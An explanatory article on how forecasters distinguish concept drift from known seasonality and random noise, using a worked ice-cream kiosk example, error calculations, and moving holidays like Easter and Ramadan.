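# Telling concept drift apart from seasonality and random noise in forecasting

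## What are a data source, a concept and concept drift?

In machine learning, concept drift is a change over time in the process that generates the data a model has to predict. A model fitted to old records works only as long as new cases resemble them, so drift makes forecasts worse. Forecasts also miss because of seasonality, a pattern that repeats with a fixed period such as a week or a year, and noise, the random deviation of single observations while the process behind them stays the same. All three first appear as a gap between the forecast and the actual figure, so forecasters can mistake one for another.

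Suppose an ice-cream seller sells 300 units in an average week and forecasts 300 for every week of the year. In week 17, in late April, the seller sells 340 because a coach party stopped at the kiosk. In week 30, in late July, sales reach 500 because it is summer. In week 43, in late October, sales are only 240 because a nearby supermarket has started selling cheap ice cream and a fifth of the customers have moved there permanently. The 40-unit miss in April comes from random noise, the 200-unit miss in July comes from seasonality, and only the 60-unit miss in October comes from concept drift.

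Researchers have worried about confusing these causes since the term "concept drift" was coined. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, an overview of the field, credits the term to Jeffrey Schlimmer and Richard Granger. Their paper *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (1986) presented STAGGER, a program that learned from examples one at a time. One task they had in mind was weather prediction. Low pressure and high wind sometimes bring rain and sometimes do not, which is noise. After a volcanic eruption, signs that used to precede rain may no longer do so, which is drift. They wrote that after any failed prediction, one has to ask whether noise caused it or the concept has begun to drift. Their other example of a changing concept was a fox that must revise its picture of a rabbit as the rabbit's coat changes between summer and winter. That change is seasonal, and researchers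 still disagree about whether seasonal changes count as concept drift.

### The seller's year in numbers

A formula gives the seller's weekly sales before the supermarket arrives:

sales in week t = 300 + 200 cos(2π(t − 30)/52) + noise

The 300 is the average level over the year. The cosine goes from 1 down to −1 and back once every 52 weeks, and multiplying it by 200 means the season raises or lowers sales by up to 200 units. Subtracting 30 from t puts the peak in week 30. Statisticians call this timing the phase. The noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of 25 units. If it follows a bell curve, sales will be within 50 units of the expected figure in about 19 weeks out of 20.

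| Week | Value of the cosine | Expected sales | Range for about 19 weeks in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (late January) | −1 | 100 | 50 to 150 |
| 17 (late April) | 0 | 300 | 250 to 350 |
| 30 (late July) | 1 | 500 | 450 to 550 |

The 340 units sold in the coach-party week are well inside the range for week 17. The table doesn't show how unevenly expected sales change over the year. They rise by about 24 units a week around week 17, almost the standard deviation of the noise, but change by less than 2 units a week around week 30. If the whole season came a week early, the seller would have a fair chance of noticing in April and almost none in late July.

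### From past records to a forecast

Žliobaitė describes prediction as a loop over cases, each with inputs X and an outcome y. For the seller, the inputs are what is known before the week begins, such as the week number, the weather forecast and the price, and the outcome is the number of units sold. At time t the seller has a history of t cases with known outcomes, plus the inputs X_{t+1} of a new case. The seller builds a model from the history and applies it to X_{t+1} to forecast y_{t+1}. A week later the seller learns the actual value of y_{t+1}, adds the complete case to the history, and repeats the process for the next case.

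Sales fit this scheme well because the outcome arrives soon after the prediction. *An overview of concept drift applications*, by Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama, contrasts food sales, where the true figure arrives at the next step, with credit scoring, where a lender who predicts whether a borrower will go bankrupt within a year must wait a year to check the prediction.

The seller can build the model from the whole history or from a selection, such as the last ten weeks or every July on record. The best choice depends on which past weeks came from the same process as the week ahead.

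### Source, concept and drift

Žliobaitė defines a source, S_t, as the probability distribution that generates the data at time t. The seller never sees this distribution and has to infer it from a single draw each week. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, conclude that detecting a change in the source is "an inherently difficult and often subjective task".

The exact 2010 definition covers problems in which the outcome is one of several classes. It defines a source by how often each class occurs and how the inputs are distributed within each class. Suppose the seller only wants to know whether a week will be busy or quiet. Half of all weeks are busy, and the temperature passes 25 degrees in 60% of the busy weeks and 10% of the quiet ones. These figures make up the source and determine the best possible forecast. By Bayes' rule, a week above 25 degrees is busy with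 probability (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 86%.

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) points out that the two ingredients together determine the joint distribution of inputs and outcome, P(X, Y), and can also be derived from it. The joint distribution is more convenient when the outcome is a number such as units sold. It gives the probability of every combination of inputs and sales.

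A concept is a fixed joint distribution that a model has to capture. A source is also a joint distribution, the one that generates the data in a given week. The same concept may be the source for many weeks, or disappear and return later.

The concept is stable if S_1 = S_2 = … = S_{t+1}, and there is concept drift if the sources at any two of these times differ. The times include t + 1, which the seller has yet to forecast, so there is drift even if the source stayed the same for the past fifty weeks and changes only at the start of the next one.

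Žliobaitė also describes uncertainty about the future as the core assumption of the problem, meaning that the forecaster does not know for certain which source will produce the next case. The forecaster can still act on a belief about the next source, and Žliobaitė lists three ways to form one. The most common, though people rarely state it, is to assume that the next source is the same as the present one. Another is to estimate the source from the new inputs by looking for past cases with similar inputs. For example, a seller who sees a heatwave in the weather forecast might check the records of earlier heatwaves. The third is to train a rule that predicts the change.

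Three rulings accompany the definition:

- Random noise is not concept drift, "because the data generating source is still the same".
- Periodic seasonality is not concept drift.
- Seasonality that is "not known with certainty" is concept drift.

Her example of the last is ice cream, whose sales peak in summer. The peak can start at a different time each year, depending on the temperature and other factors, so nobody knows exactly when it will start.

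If the source is simply the distribution of weekly sales, the definition alone would count an ordinary summer as drift, because sales centre on 100 in week 4 and on 500 in week 30, so the two weeks have different sources. The separate rule on periodic seasonality excludes this case. A change counts as concept drift only if the forecaster could not have foreseen it with certainty, so the term is narrower than "any change of source".

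Other standard works use similar language. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, a later review with the same main title, describe "unforeseeable changes" in the distribution behind the data, and Read and Žliobaitė use the same adjective in their formal definition. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, write that the field generally assumes change is unpredictable, although people can know of it ahead of time in particular situations. All of these works state the condition of unpredictability only in words. Their formulas are inequalities between two distributions, with no term for what the forecaster knew. According to Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, most existing definitions count any change in the joint distribution as drift.

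### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relation

The joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) describes how often each kind of input occurs. P(Y | X) describes how likely each outcome is for given input values, which is the relation a forecasting model uses. Either factor can change alone, or both can change together.

*DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026), a paper on supply-chain forecasting, gives an example of a change in the inputs alone, in which a promotion that used to be rare becomes common. Suppose a product sells 100 units in an ordinary week and 250 in a promotion week, and promotions go from one week in ten to one week in two. Average weekly sales rise from 115 to 175 units, but a model that takes "promotion or not" as an input still correctly forecasts 100 and 250.

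*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives a companion example in which the relation changes. A model has learned from two years of records that a 20% price cut multiplies demand by 2.5. A new competitor then begins running frequent promotions, and the same cut now multiplies demand by only 1.6. For the product above, the model still forecasts 250 units for a promotion week, but the shop sells 160. Total demand may look steady throughout, so a manager who watches only the totals could miss the change.

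Many researchers call a change in P(Y | X) real drift and a change in P(X) alone virtual drift. Gama and colleagues list contradictory earlier uses of "virtual drift", including one for changes that move the boundary between classes and one for changes that leave the target concept unchanged. In 2010 Žliobaitė chose not to separate real from virtual drift because Bayes' rule links the probability of each class to the distribution of the inputs within it. In a later survey with Gama, she does separate them and argues that only changes that affect the prediction require adaptation.

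The promotion figures support the later view, but a change in the inputs leaves a model's forecasts right only if the model was already right about those inputs. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, note that such a change can bring in cases that were scarce in the training data and so reduce accuracy even though the relation has not changed. A seller with two promotion weeks on record can estimate a promotion's effect only roughly, and that imprecision matters much more once half the weeks are promotions.

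The choice of inputs also affects whether a change appears in the inputs or in their relation to sales. When the supermarket starts selling ice cream, the kiosk sells fewer units at the same week number, temperature and price, so the relation has changed. If the supermarket's price had been an input all along, the same event could have been a change in the inputs that left the relation the same.

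### How a change unfolds over time

Researchers also classify drift by how it unfolds, commonly into four patterns. In sudden drift, one source replaces another at once, as when the supermarket fills its freezer on a Monday and the kiosk's customers leave that week. In gradual drift, both sources stay active for a time, but the old one supplies fewer and fewer of the cases, as when the supermarket discounts its ice cream one week in five at first and most weeks by the end of the year. In incremental drift, the data pass through a chain of sources, each slightly different from the last, as when a few families move out of the neighbourhood every month. In recurring drift, an earlier source returns, as when the supermarket stops selling ice cream and the kiosk's old customers come back.

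These names cover only the most common shapes. Žliobaitė counts 2^t possible sequences for two sources and t observations, which comes to about 4.5 quadrillion for a year of weekly observations. She also observes that the first few cases from the new source in a gradual drift are easy to mistake for noise, and that incremental drift becomes visible only over a longer period.

Recurring drift is the kind of drift most like seasonality, because in both an old source returns. Žliobaitė's distinction is that a season returns after a fixed period, while a recurring context (her term for the returning source) "is not certainly periodic", and nobody knows in advance when it will reappear.

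## Why is a known seasonal cycle not concept drift?

The seller's sales in January and July come from different distributions, centred on 100 and 500 units. Sales in one July and the next come from the same distribution. A forecaster who takes account of the week of the year therefore faces a process that does not change. With Y for weekly sales and W for the week of the year:

P(Y | W = 4) ≠ P(Y | W = 30), but P(Y | W = 30) is the same every year

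A model that takes the week number W as an input has only one relation to learn between week number and sales, so the seller can fit it once and use it in every season. Read and Žliobaitė treat the weather the same way. They call hotter summers and cooler winters "just part of the concept" because the process is moving towards a known outcome, and they add that a forecaster can include time as an input.

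The relation that produces the forecast, P(Y | X), stays the same from week to week. P(X) does change, because all of its probability moves from week 29 to week 30, and under the bare formula for drift this might count as virtual drift. But the change is predictable from the calendar, and over a full year the joint distribution of week number and sales matches that of the year before.

### Learning when the next source is known

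Žliobaitė writes that a forecaster who knew the next source for certain could divide the data by source, then either fit a model to each part or learn the parts together. Machine-learning researchers call the second approach multitask learning, because related tasks share whatever their records have in common.

In week 29, the seller knows that the next figure will come from the week-30 source. The seller can estimate it by averaging only the figures from earlier week 30s, but this estimate improves slowly because each year adds only one figure. The seller can also fit a smooth curve to the whole year, so that data from weeks 29 and 31 help improve the estimate for week 30.

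Either way, the seller doesn't have to detect a change or discard old records. Sales from a July eight years ago predict next July's sales as well as those from the most recent July. But after the supermarket opens its freezer, every record from before October overstates what the kiosk will sell.

### How a model takes in the cycle

*Long, multiple and non-periodic seasonal cycles*, a chapter of a demand-forecasting textbook, describes several ways to model seasonality. One is to use seasonal dummies, which are inputs that equal 1 in one season and 0 in all others. Six dummies cover the days of the week, because a day with six zeros must be the seventh. Covering the weeks of the year takes 51. A regression with only these inputs forecasts week 30 as the average of past week 30s, so it estimates each week separately.

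Sine and cosine terms, also known as Fourier terms or harmonics, do the same job with fewer inputs. In the seller's formula the timing of the peak sits inside the cosine, where an ordinary linear regression cannot estimate it. A trigonometric identity gets round this by replacing the shifted wave with two unshifted ones:

sales in week t = β₀ + β₁ sin(2πt/52) + β₂ cos(2πt/52) + noise

For the seller, β₀ is 300, β₁ is about −93 and β₂ is about −177. The seasonal swing is √(93² + 177²), or about 200 units, and the signs and ratio of β₁ and β₂ put the peak in week 30. All three coefficients are the same in every season and every year.

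Real seasons are rarely this smooth. A forecaster can add pairs of waves that repeat two, three or more times a year, and each pair allows a more jagged pattern. *Dynamic harmonic regression*, from the online forecasting textbook OTexts, fits one to six pairs to monthly Australian spending on cafes, restaurants and takeaway food from 2004 to 2016. Five pairs score best on a measure that weighs fit against the number of coefficients. Six pairs would have been equivalent to a full set of monthly dummies. *Some useful predictors*, from the same textbook, explains that the first eleven sine and cosine terms give exactly the same forecasts as eleven monthly dummies. Waves mainly save inputs when the season is long, such as the 52 weeks of a year.

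Waves can also represent a year that isn't a whole number of weeks. A year lasts about 52.18 weeks, so a model that repeats every 52 weeks slips against the real year by about a week every five or six years. Around week 17, when the seller's expected sales rise by 24 units a week, a one-week slip would raise the typical miss from 25 units, which comes from noise alone, to about 35. Replacing 52 with 52.18 in the wave formula removes the slip, but dummies can't represent a fraction of a week.

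The simplest method uses last year's sales in a given week as the forecast for the same week this year. It needs no fitting, but it copies last year's noise. The coach party that added 40 units in April would add 40 units to next April's forecast too.

*Handling Concept Drift in Global Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Godahewa and colleagues, 2023) presents ways for forecasting models to adapt to sudden, incremental and gradual drift. It leaves out changes that recur periodically because seasonal dummy variables and Fourier terms already handle them easily.

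The choice of model matters as well as the inputs. *Demand forecasting for fast-moving products in grocery retail* (Moskalev, 2019) forecasts daily sales at a European supermarket a week ahead. It uses three pairs of waves for the weekly cycle and one pair for the yearly cycle in products that have one. A regression on these waves, the weather and promotions, with a component for errors that carry over from day to day, forecast better than two kinds of neural network. The networks did better when Moskalev removed the seasonality from the data beforehand than when he gave them the waves as inputs.

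### What the calendar is worth to the seller

Suppose the seller ignores the calendar and forecasts each week's sales as the average of the previous four weeks. This trailing average is sensible when sales have no season. With a season, the forecast always lags, because the sales it uses are on average 2.5 weeks old. Expected sales in weeks 13 to 16 are 207, 229, 252 and 276 units, which average 241. Expected sales in week 17 are 300, so the forecast is 59 units too low. In week 43, when sales are falling, it is 59 units too high.

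The typical miss over a whole year has three parts:

1. **The lag.** Averaging four successive weeks of a cosine wave gives the same wave 2.5 weeks late and about 1% smaller. Subtracting it from the true wave leaves another wave, about 60 units high. The root mean square of a wave is its height divided by √2, here about 42 units, which gives a mean squared error of 1,796.
2. **Noise in the average.** Each of the four past weeks contains noise with a variance of 25², or 625. Averaging four of them divides the variance by four, to 156.
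3. **Noise in the week ahead.** This adds another 625, whatever the method.

The sum is 2,577, so the RMSE, its square root, is about 51 units. The lag accounts for 70% of the squared error. For a forecaster who knows the exact seasonal curve, the only error left comes from noise in the week ahead, and the RMSE is 25.

Forecasters have to estimate the seasonal curve, which makes their forecasts slightly less accurate. With two years of records, an average for each week of the year has half the noise variance of a single week, so the RMSE is 25√(1 + 1/2), or about 31. The sine and cosine regression estimates only three coefficients from all 104 weeks of data, so its RMSE is 25√(1 + 3/104), or about 25.4.

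| Forecasting method | RMSE in units |
|---|---|
| Average of the last four weeks | 51 |
| Same week last year | 35 |
| Separate average for each week, from two years | 31 |
| Sine and cosine regression, fitted to two years | 25.4 |
| Exact seasonal curve | 25 |

The same process generates the sales in all five rows. The extra error in the top row comes from leaving out the calendar, not from any change in customers' behaviour. A seller who watched only the trailing average would see sales beat the forecast for most of the spring and might conclude that the business was growing.

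The trailing average's one advantage is that it adapts to a lasting change in demand. After the supermarket takes a fifth of the customers, the average adjusts within a few weeks, while a seasonal curve fitted to earlier years keeps forecasting 300 units for a week that now brings 240. A fixed model suits seasonality because the seasonal pattern repeats each year.

### What the seller has to know

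Knowing the cycle means knowing the distribution of sales for each week. The actual figure will still differ from the forecast by about 25 units. For the seller's week number to do all the work, several things have to hold:

- **The period is stable.** One round of the cycle always takes a year.
- **The timing is stable.** The peak stays in week 30. If warm weather can bring it forward by an unknown number of weeks, Žliobaitė counts the same cycle as drift.
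- **The shape is stable.** If local schools moved part of their summer holiday to October, sales would gain a second hump that the old curve lacks.
- **The size is stable.** If the swing shrank from 200 units to 150, the forecast for week 30 would be 50 units too high, although the forecast for week 17 would still be right.
- **The calendar is available when the seller makes the forecast.** The seller can look up the week number of any future date. Next July's temperature is a different matter, and a model that uses it needs a weather forecast, with errors of its own.

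Only data can show how often real seasonal patterns meet these conditions. OTexts describes seasonality as "usually remarkably constant" and says a fixed pattern is a serious limitation only for long series. Statistical offices allow for more change. *Elucidating Easter's Economic Effects* (Créquer and Clendon, 2008), by two statisticians at Statistics New Zealand, explains that their office's software estimates each year's seasonal pattern mainly from the surrounding years, so the pattern can change over time.

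The two positions are compatible if seasons change slowly. A fixed seasonal curve may then fit well over five years but badly over thirty. The repeating part of the seasonal pattern is still not drift, but a gradual change in the pattern's size or shape is drift unless the forecaster could have foreseen that change too.

### Holidays that move

Some yearly events have no fixed date in the ordinary calendar. Easter Sunday can fall anywhere from 22 March to 25 April. Lunar New Year ranges from 21 January to 20 February, according to *Analyzing China's Consumer Price Index Comparatively with that of United States* (2019). The Islamic year has only 354 or 355 days, so Ramadan starts about 11 days earlier each year and moves through all the seasons.

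*Long, multiple and non-periodic seasonal cycles* classifies holidays that move from year to year as "non-periodic seasonality". Žliobaitė's exemption for periodic seasonality does not literally cover them, but her reason for the exemption does. People can compute the dates of Easter and Lunar New Year many years ahead, and Ramadan to within about a day, since in many countries its start depends on a sighting of the new moon. The forecaster therefore knows which weeks the holiday will affect. The week of the year fails as an input because the holiday does not stay in the same week, and a better calendar input fixes this.

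Suppose a kiosk sells 90 extra units in Easter week. In standard week numbering, Easter Sunday fell in week 13 in 2024, week 16 in 2025 and week 14 in 2026. A seller who averages each week of the year over those three years adds 30 units to the forecasts for weeks 13, 14 and 16. In 2027 Easter falls in week 12, so the forecast for that week will be 90 units too low, and the forecasts for the other three weeks will be 30 units too high. If the seller instead uses an input that equals 1 in Easter week and 0 otherwise, all three past Easters contribute to a single estimate, and the forecast adds the 90 units to week 12.

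Forecasters build calendar inputs in several ways. *Forecasting trends in food security with real time data* (2023) covers four mainly Muslim countries, where the measure of food consumption dips during Ramadan and recovers afterwards. The model receives a 1 for dates in Ramadan and a 0 for all others, and these values can be set for future dates too. For monthly data on Chinese prices, researchers have counted how many days of each month the Spring Festival affects. *ARIMA_PLUS* (2025) describes the forecasting system in Google's BigQuery database, which includes a list of holidays by country. Users can add their own holidays by giving a date and the number of days affected before and after it. In daily data, the system treats the week of Thanksgiving as seven separate holidays because the effect can differ sharply from one day to the next.

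Another solution is to change the calendar. *Human Sexual Cycles are Driven by Culture and Match Collective Moods* (2017) arranges the same weekly data in several calendars, including one centred on Christmas and another on Eid al-Fitr, the festival at the end of Ramadan. The Eid-centred calendar keeps the festival in the same position every year, whereas its position changes from year to year in the Christmas-centred one.

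Not all forecasting software accepts such inputs. *Weekly, daily and sub-daily data*, another section of the online textbook, recommends dummy variables for moving holidays but notes that two popular families of automatic seasonal models cannot include them. A company that uses one of these models will make large forecast errors around Easter every year, even though it knows the date.

### How much a moving holiday can distort the figures

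British retail figures for spring 2026 show how much the date of Easter can affect year-on-year comparisons. Retail Gazette's *BRC finds April retail sales fell as uncertainty dented spending* (2026) reports that total sales in the four weeks to 2 May were 3% lower than a year earlier, whereas in April 2025 they had grown by 7%. The run-up to Easter fell in April in 2025 and in March in 2026, so these two figures alone don't establish that demand had turned sharply. Across March and April combined, sales rose by 1.5%. The shift between months was most visible in food sales, which were up 6.8% on the year in March, as Dabo (2026) reports in *Early Easter drives UK food sales surge*, and down 2.5% in April.

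The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) counted Good Friday in its March period and Easter Monday in its April period, and corrected for the shift. Its method notes list Easter as a calendar effect and Christmas as a seasonal effect, and it removes both from its adjusted figures. The distinction matters for the calculation because Christmas always falls in December, while Easter changes months. Neither effect is concept drift, because forecasters know in advance when both holidays will fall.

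Créquer and Clendon measured the effect of adding Easter to a model that already included the ordinary season. They used separate inputs for the days before, during and after the holiday, because people may buy carpets before Easter and stay away from the shops during it. For each series, they calculated how much of the typical period-to-period movement remained as unexplained noise.

| New Zealand series | Noise share without Easter | Noise share with Easter |
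|---|---|---|
| Sales of furnishings and floor coverings (quarterly) | 4.45% | 1.65% |
| Guest nights in commercial accommodation (monthly) | 1.55% | 0.76% |
| Permits for new dwellings (monthly) | 8.05% | 8.09% |

Easter accounted for more than half of the apparent noise in furnishings. The two statisticians also introduced a better model of the rest of the series at the same time, which may explain some of the improvement in guest nights. For dwelling permits, the noise share hardly moved, but the ordinary season's share fell from 74.66% to 72.11%, while the calendar's share rose by about the same amount. Easter falls in April about three years in four, so the model had been treating it as a feature of April. When Easter came in March, both months looked abnormal. In one such year, the adjusted figures had shown permits falling by about 3% in March and 6% in April. With Easter in the model,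 they fell by about 6% in March and 0.5% in April, so almost all of the decline came in March.

These results describe how well the models fit past data, so they don't show how much better the forecasts would have been. The furnishings series also contains only 12 Easters from which to estimate three effects. *Modeling and Model Selection for Moving Holidays*, a US Census Bureau paper, states that models that ignore moving holidays often forecast less well and that their residuals may show a lack of fit.

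A holiday's effect on sales can change even when its date is known. Créquer and Clendon report that New Zealand shops changed their opening hours over the Easter weekend, which moved some buying from the days before the holiday into the holiday itself. This changed the relation between "days to Easter" and sales, so it was concept drift for a forecaster who had no warning of the new hours. Similarly, the model in the study of Chinese prices includes the Spring Festival, whose date people knew, but it needed a separate adjustment for the severe snow that hit southern China from mid-January to the end of February 2008, around the time of the festival.

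### Could the date explain away every change?

If we let the week of the year explain the summer peak, it seems that the full date could explain any change in sales. The supermarket's arrival would become part of a fixed relation between date and sales, with sales following one curve before a certain Monday in October and a lower curve after it. Each date occurs only once, so the distribution of sales for a given date could never change, and by definition there would be no concept drift.

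Unlike the date, the week of the year repeats. After ten years, the seller has ten observations of week 30 and can use them to forecast the eleventh and check whether they agree with one another. When forecasting next Monday, the seller has no earlier observations of that date. A relation with one curve before the supermarket arrives and another afterwards does exist, but the seller can't write it down until the supermarket has arrived.

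A model that takes the raw date as an input has to extrapolate. A decision tree, which sorts past cases into groups, would put next week in the same group as the latest weeks and so predict no change. A linear trend would extend past growth into the future. Either prediction may turn out well, but both rest on guesses about the next source, and uncertainty about the next source defines the problem of concept drift. Žliobaitė lists a method that adds a time stamp to the inputs among the ways of adapting to drift.

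The input has to repeat, even if the full calendar rarely does. Créquer and Clendon note that the sequence of Easter dates takes 5,700,000 years to repeat. The week before Easter still comes every year, so a shop with ten years of records has data on ten of them.

The reply also depends on having records from earlier years. A kiosk in its first year has no earlier week 30, so the owner cannot tell from its own sales whether the rise in June and July is seasonal or a lasting gain in customers. The owner might borrow the pattern from a similar kiosk, but without that, the week number is no more informative than the date.

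## Why does the same cycle become drift when its timing is uncertain?

Ice-cream sales peak every summer, but a warm April can bring the rise forward and a cold May can hold it back. The seller's formula has so far put the peak in week 30 every year. A shift φ, measured in weeks, lets it move:

sales in week t = 300 + 200 cos(2π(t − 30 − φ)/52) + noise

With φ = −3 the peak comes in week 27, and with φ = 3 it comes in week 33. The average level, the size of the swing, the period and the noise don't change. Each year has a single value of φ, which the seller doesn't yet know on 1 January.

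Suppose the seller is forecasting sales for week 17. They will centre on 300 units if the season is on time, 371 if it is three weeks early, and 229 if it is three weeks late. The seller knows all the possible distributions, including those for timings in between, but not which one will produce the next figure. When the timing was fixed, the week number was enough to identify that source. Now it only narrows the possibilities, so the seller is again uncertain about the next source, which Žliobaitė treats as central to concept drift. She also lists "irregular seasonality" among the causes of drift in predicting bus and train journey times.

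In a later overview, Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama sort changes by how far people can foresee them, and they give the summer rise in ice-cream sales as an example of a change that is easy to identify. This seems to contradict her earlier passage, but the two are consistent if the rise is predictable and its date is not. Everyone knows that sales will be higher in July than in January, but a seller ordering for the third week of April needs to know whether the rise has begun.

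### What a wrong date costs

Suppose the seller forecasts with the usual curve, and the season comes δ weeks late. Leaving noise aside, the miss in week t is the difference between two waves of the same height A, which is 200 for the seller:

A cos(2π(t − 30 − δ)/52) − A cos(2π(t − 30)/52)

A trigonometric identity turns this difference into a single wave:

2A sin(πδ/52) × sin(2π(t − 30 − δ/2)/52)

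The part before the multiplication sign doesn't depend on the week, so it is the height of the error wave. The mean square of a wave over a full cycle is half its squared height, which gives

mean squared error from timing = 2A² sin²(πδ/52) = A²(1 − cos(2πδ/52))

Whether the season comes three weeks early or late, the cosine is about 0.935. The mean squared error is then 40,000 × 0.065, or about 2,600, so the root mean squared error is about 51 units, twice the standard deviation of the noise. In the worst week, the error is about 72 units.

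| Shift of the season | Typical miss from timing | Miss in the worst week | RMSE with noise included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 17 | 24 | 30 |
| 2 weeks | 34 | 48 | 42 |
| 3 weeks | 51 | 72 | 57 |
| 4 weeks | 68 | 96 | 72 |
| 6 weeks | 100 | 142 | 103 |

The average of the last four weeks ignores the calendar, so its RMSE is 51 units wherever the peak falls. It did badly against a fixed season, but once the season is more than about 2.6 weeks early or late, the seller would do better with this average than with perfect knowledge of the normal year.

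In a year when the season comes three weeks early, the forecast errors are largest in spring and autumn. Sales exceed the forecast by about 72 units in weeks 15 and 16 and fall short by about 72 in weeks 41 and 42, while in week 30 the forecast is only 13 units too high. The errors cancel over the whole year, so the forecast of annual sales is still right.

Squared error penalizes predicting a seasonal peak too early or too late in the same way, but the two mistakes can affect a shop differently. Žliobaitė and colleagues point out that a shop that predicts a peak in food sales too early can still sell the extra stock later, while one that predicts it too late throws the excess away. Deciding how much stock to hold against such errors is separate from making the forecast.

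### Why hedging between the possible dates helps so little

A seller might find from old records that φ is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of three weeks. Before the year starts, the forecast with the smallest mean squared error is then the average of the possible curves, weighted by their probability.

Averaging waves with different timings lowers the peak and fills in the trough, because the top of one wave coincides with the slopes of others. The result is still a wave with its peak in week 30, but its height is

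200 × exp(−(2π × 3/52)²/2), or about 187

The forecast for week 30 falls from 500 to 487, and the forecast for week 4 rises from 100 to 113. The typical miss from timing is still about 50 units. Keeping the full height of 200 would have added less than one unit to that miss.

Flattening the curve barely helps because the seller already had the height right. The date is uncertain, so no single curve can be right in April for both an early year and a late one. The error from timing is largest when sales change fastest, with a typical miss of 68 units in week 17 compared with 17 in week 30.

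The flattened curve also matches no actual year, since every summer in this example peaks at 500. A seller who averages ten years of sales by week number can produce this curve accidentally. The averaging mixes early and late seasons, so the resulting summer is lower and broader than in any of the ten years.

### Learning the date from the season's first weeks

The seller can find out what kind of year it is before autumn, because each week's sales give some information about the timing.

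Suppose, for simplicity, that the year has only two levels. Sales average 150 units a week in the low season and 250 in the high season, with noise with a standard deviation of 40. In mid-April, the seller estimates from past years that there is a 0.3 chance the high season has begun. The forecast is then 0.3 × 250 + 0.7 × 150, or 180 units.

Sales come in at 210. That is 1.5 standard deviations above the low-season average and 1 standard deviation below the high-season average. For a bell curve, the relative likelihoods of these two deviations are

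- exp(−1.5²/2), or about 0.32, if the season is still low
- exp(−1²/2), or about 0.61, if the high season has begun

So a figure of 210 is about 1.87 times as likely in the high season as in the low season. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the high season by this ratio, which raises them from 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, to 0.80. The probability of the high season is then 0.80/1.80, or about 0.44. If the season doesn't change, the forecast for the following week rises from 180 to about 194 units.

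After one better-than-expected week, the seller still puts the probability that the high season has started slightly below one half. A second week of 210 would raise it to about 0.60, or a little higher if the seller also allows for the season to begin between the two weeks. A single week of 250 would have raised the probability from 0.3 to 0.91, while a week of 200, halfway between the two averages, would have left it at 0.3.

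The probability changes faster when there is less noise. If the standard deviation were 20 rather than 40, the same week of 210 would have raised the probability to about 0.84. Schlimmer and Granger asked whether noise or a changing concept caused a miss. The seller cannot be certain here, but with known levels and a known prior chance can calculate how likely each explanation is.

φ is easier to estimate with the smooth formula. A one-week shift changes expected sales in week 17 by about one standard deviation of the noise, so one figure from late April is enough to estimate φ with a standard error of about a week, and four figures reduce that to about half a week. The typical forecast error from timing over a full cycle would then be about 9 units instead of 50.

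The seller can make that estimate quickly only by assuming that nothing except the timing can vary. Sales of 371 units in week 17 fit a season that is three weeks early, but they also fit a kiosk that has permanently gained a quarter more customers. The first explanation leads to a forecast of 487 units for week 30, in July, and the second to a forecast of about 618.

### Seasons as a special case of recurring contexts

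In this example, the low season and the high season are two concepts that alternate. A season with an uncertain start is a recurring context, and people can predict roughly when it will return because summer always comes between spring and autumn. Other recurring contexts are much less predictable.

Žliobaitė's example of a recurring context is a news reader called Kate who looks up the biographies of Formula 1 drivers. Her interest depends on the race calendar, but she doesn't read the biographies during the races because she is watching. She may look them up in the middle of the following week, and which drivers interest her may depend on who won. A forecaster with the race calendar would know roughly when her interest was likely to return, but not the exact day or which drivers she would look up.

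Formal definitions of recurrence usually leave out timing. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025), a paper on forecasting time series as the data arrive, defines recurring drift by three times t₁ < t₂ < t₃ at which the active concepts satisfy C(t₁) = C(t₃) ≠ C(t₂). A season that returned on the same day every year would also satisfy this definition. *A survey on machine learning for recurring concept drifting data streams* (Suárez-Cetrulo, Quintana and Cervantes, 2023) treats timing as a separate property. It calls drifts periodic if they occur at regular intervals and irregular otherwise, and recurring drift can be either. A perfectly regular summer therefore counts as drift in the survey's terminology, but not in Žliobaitė's.

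Keeping old records helps a forecaster when a concept returns, whatever we call this pattern. *Recall or Relearn?* (2026) measures how much it helps, using a pretrained model that reads a set of past cases and predicts new ones from them without refitting. In three artificial data streams, a concept disappeared and later came back. When the model could read only the most recent cases, its accuracy over the first five batches after the return was between 0.17 and 0.51. When the experimenters gave it past cases from the returning concept, accuracy was at least 0.99.

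The second version relied on the experimenters knowing which concept had returned, which no forecaster would know. The streams also lacked the overlap that makes April hard for the ice-cream seller. Discarding the stale cases as soon as a detector flagged the change also restored accuracy in this test, because two batches supplied enough new cases to replace them. A kiosk gets one new figure a week, so it would have to wait much longer for enough replacements.

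Another experiment in *Recall or Relearn?* is closer to the seller's problem. The method stored its past cases in fixed segments of 500. Using the stored cases beat a fresh start by 3.09 points when the concepts changed exactly at the segment boundaries, but did 3.67 points worse when they changed 200 cases into a segment. Realigning the segments with the changes brought the advantage back to 3.01 points. The data were the same each time, and only their grouping into segments differed. A seller who files sales by week number creates the same misalignment whenever the season moves, because "week 17" then holds some weeks from before the rise and some from after it.

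### How strongly the weather moves sales

The seller's three-week shift is an assumption. Published evidence is mostly about how much sales respond to the weather, which Žliobaitė gives as the cause of the moving peak.

Lancaster University (2015) reports an estimate that ice-cream demand in Britain rises 1.2% for each 1% rise in temperature. The estimate combines typical monthly temperatures with the share of revenue that a major producer earned in the second and third quarters of the year, about 68%. At that rate, an August one degree hotter than usual would bring about 6% more sales. For a kiosk that sells nearly 500 units in an early August week, this is about 30 units, slightly more than the standard deviation of the noise.

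The estimate compares summer with winter rather than warm Augusts with cool ones, so it counts all the effects of summer's school holidays, tourists and longer evenings as effects of temperature. An unusually warm week in term time might add less than the estimate implies.

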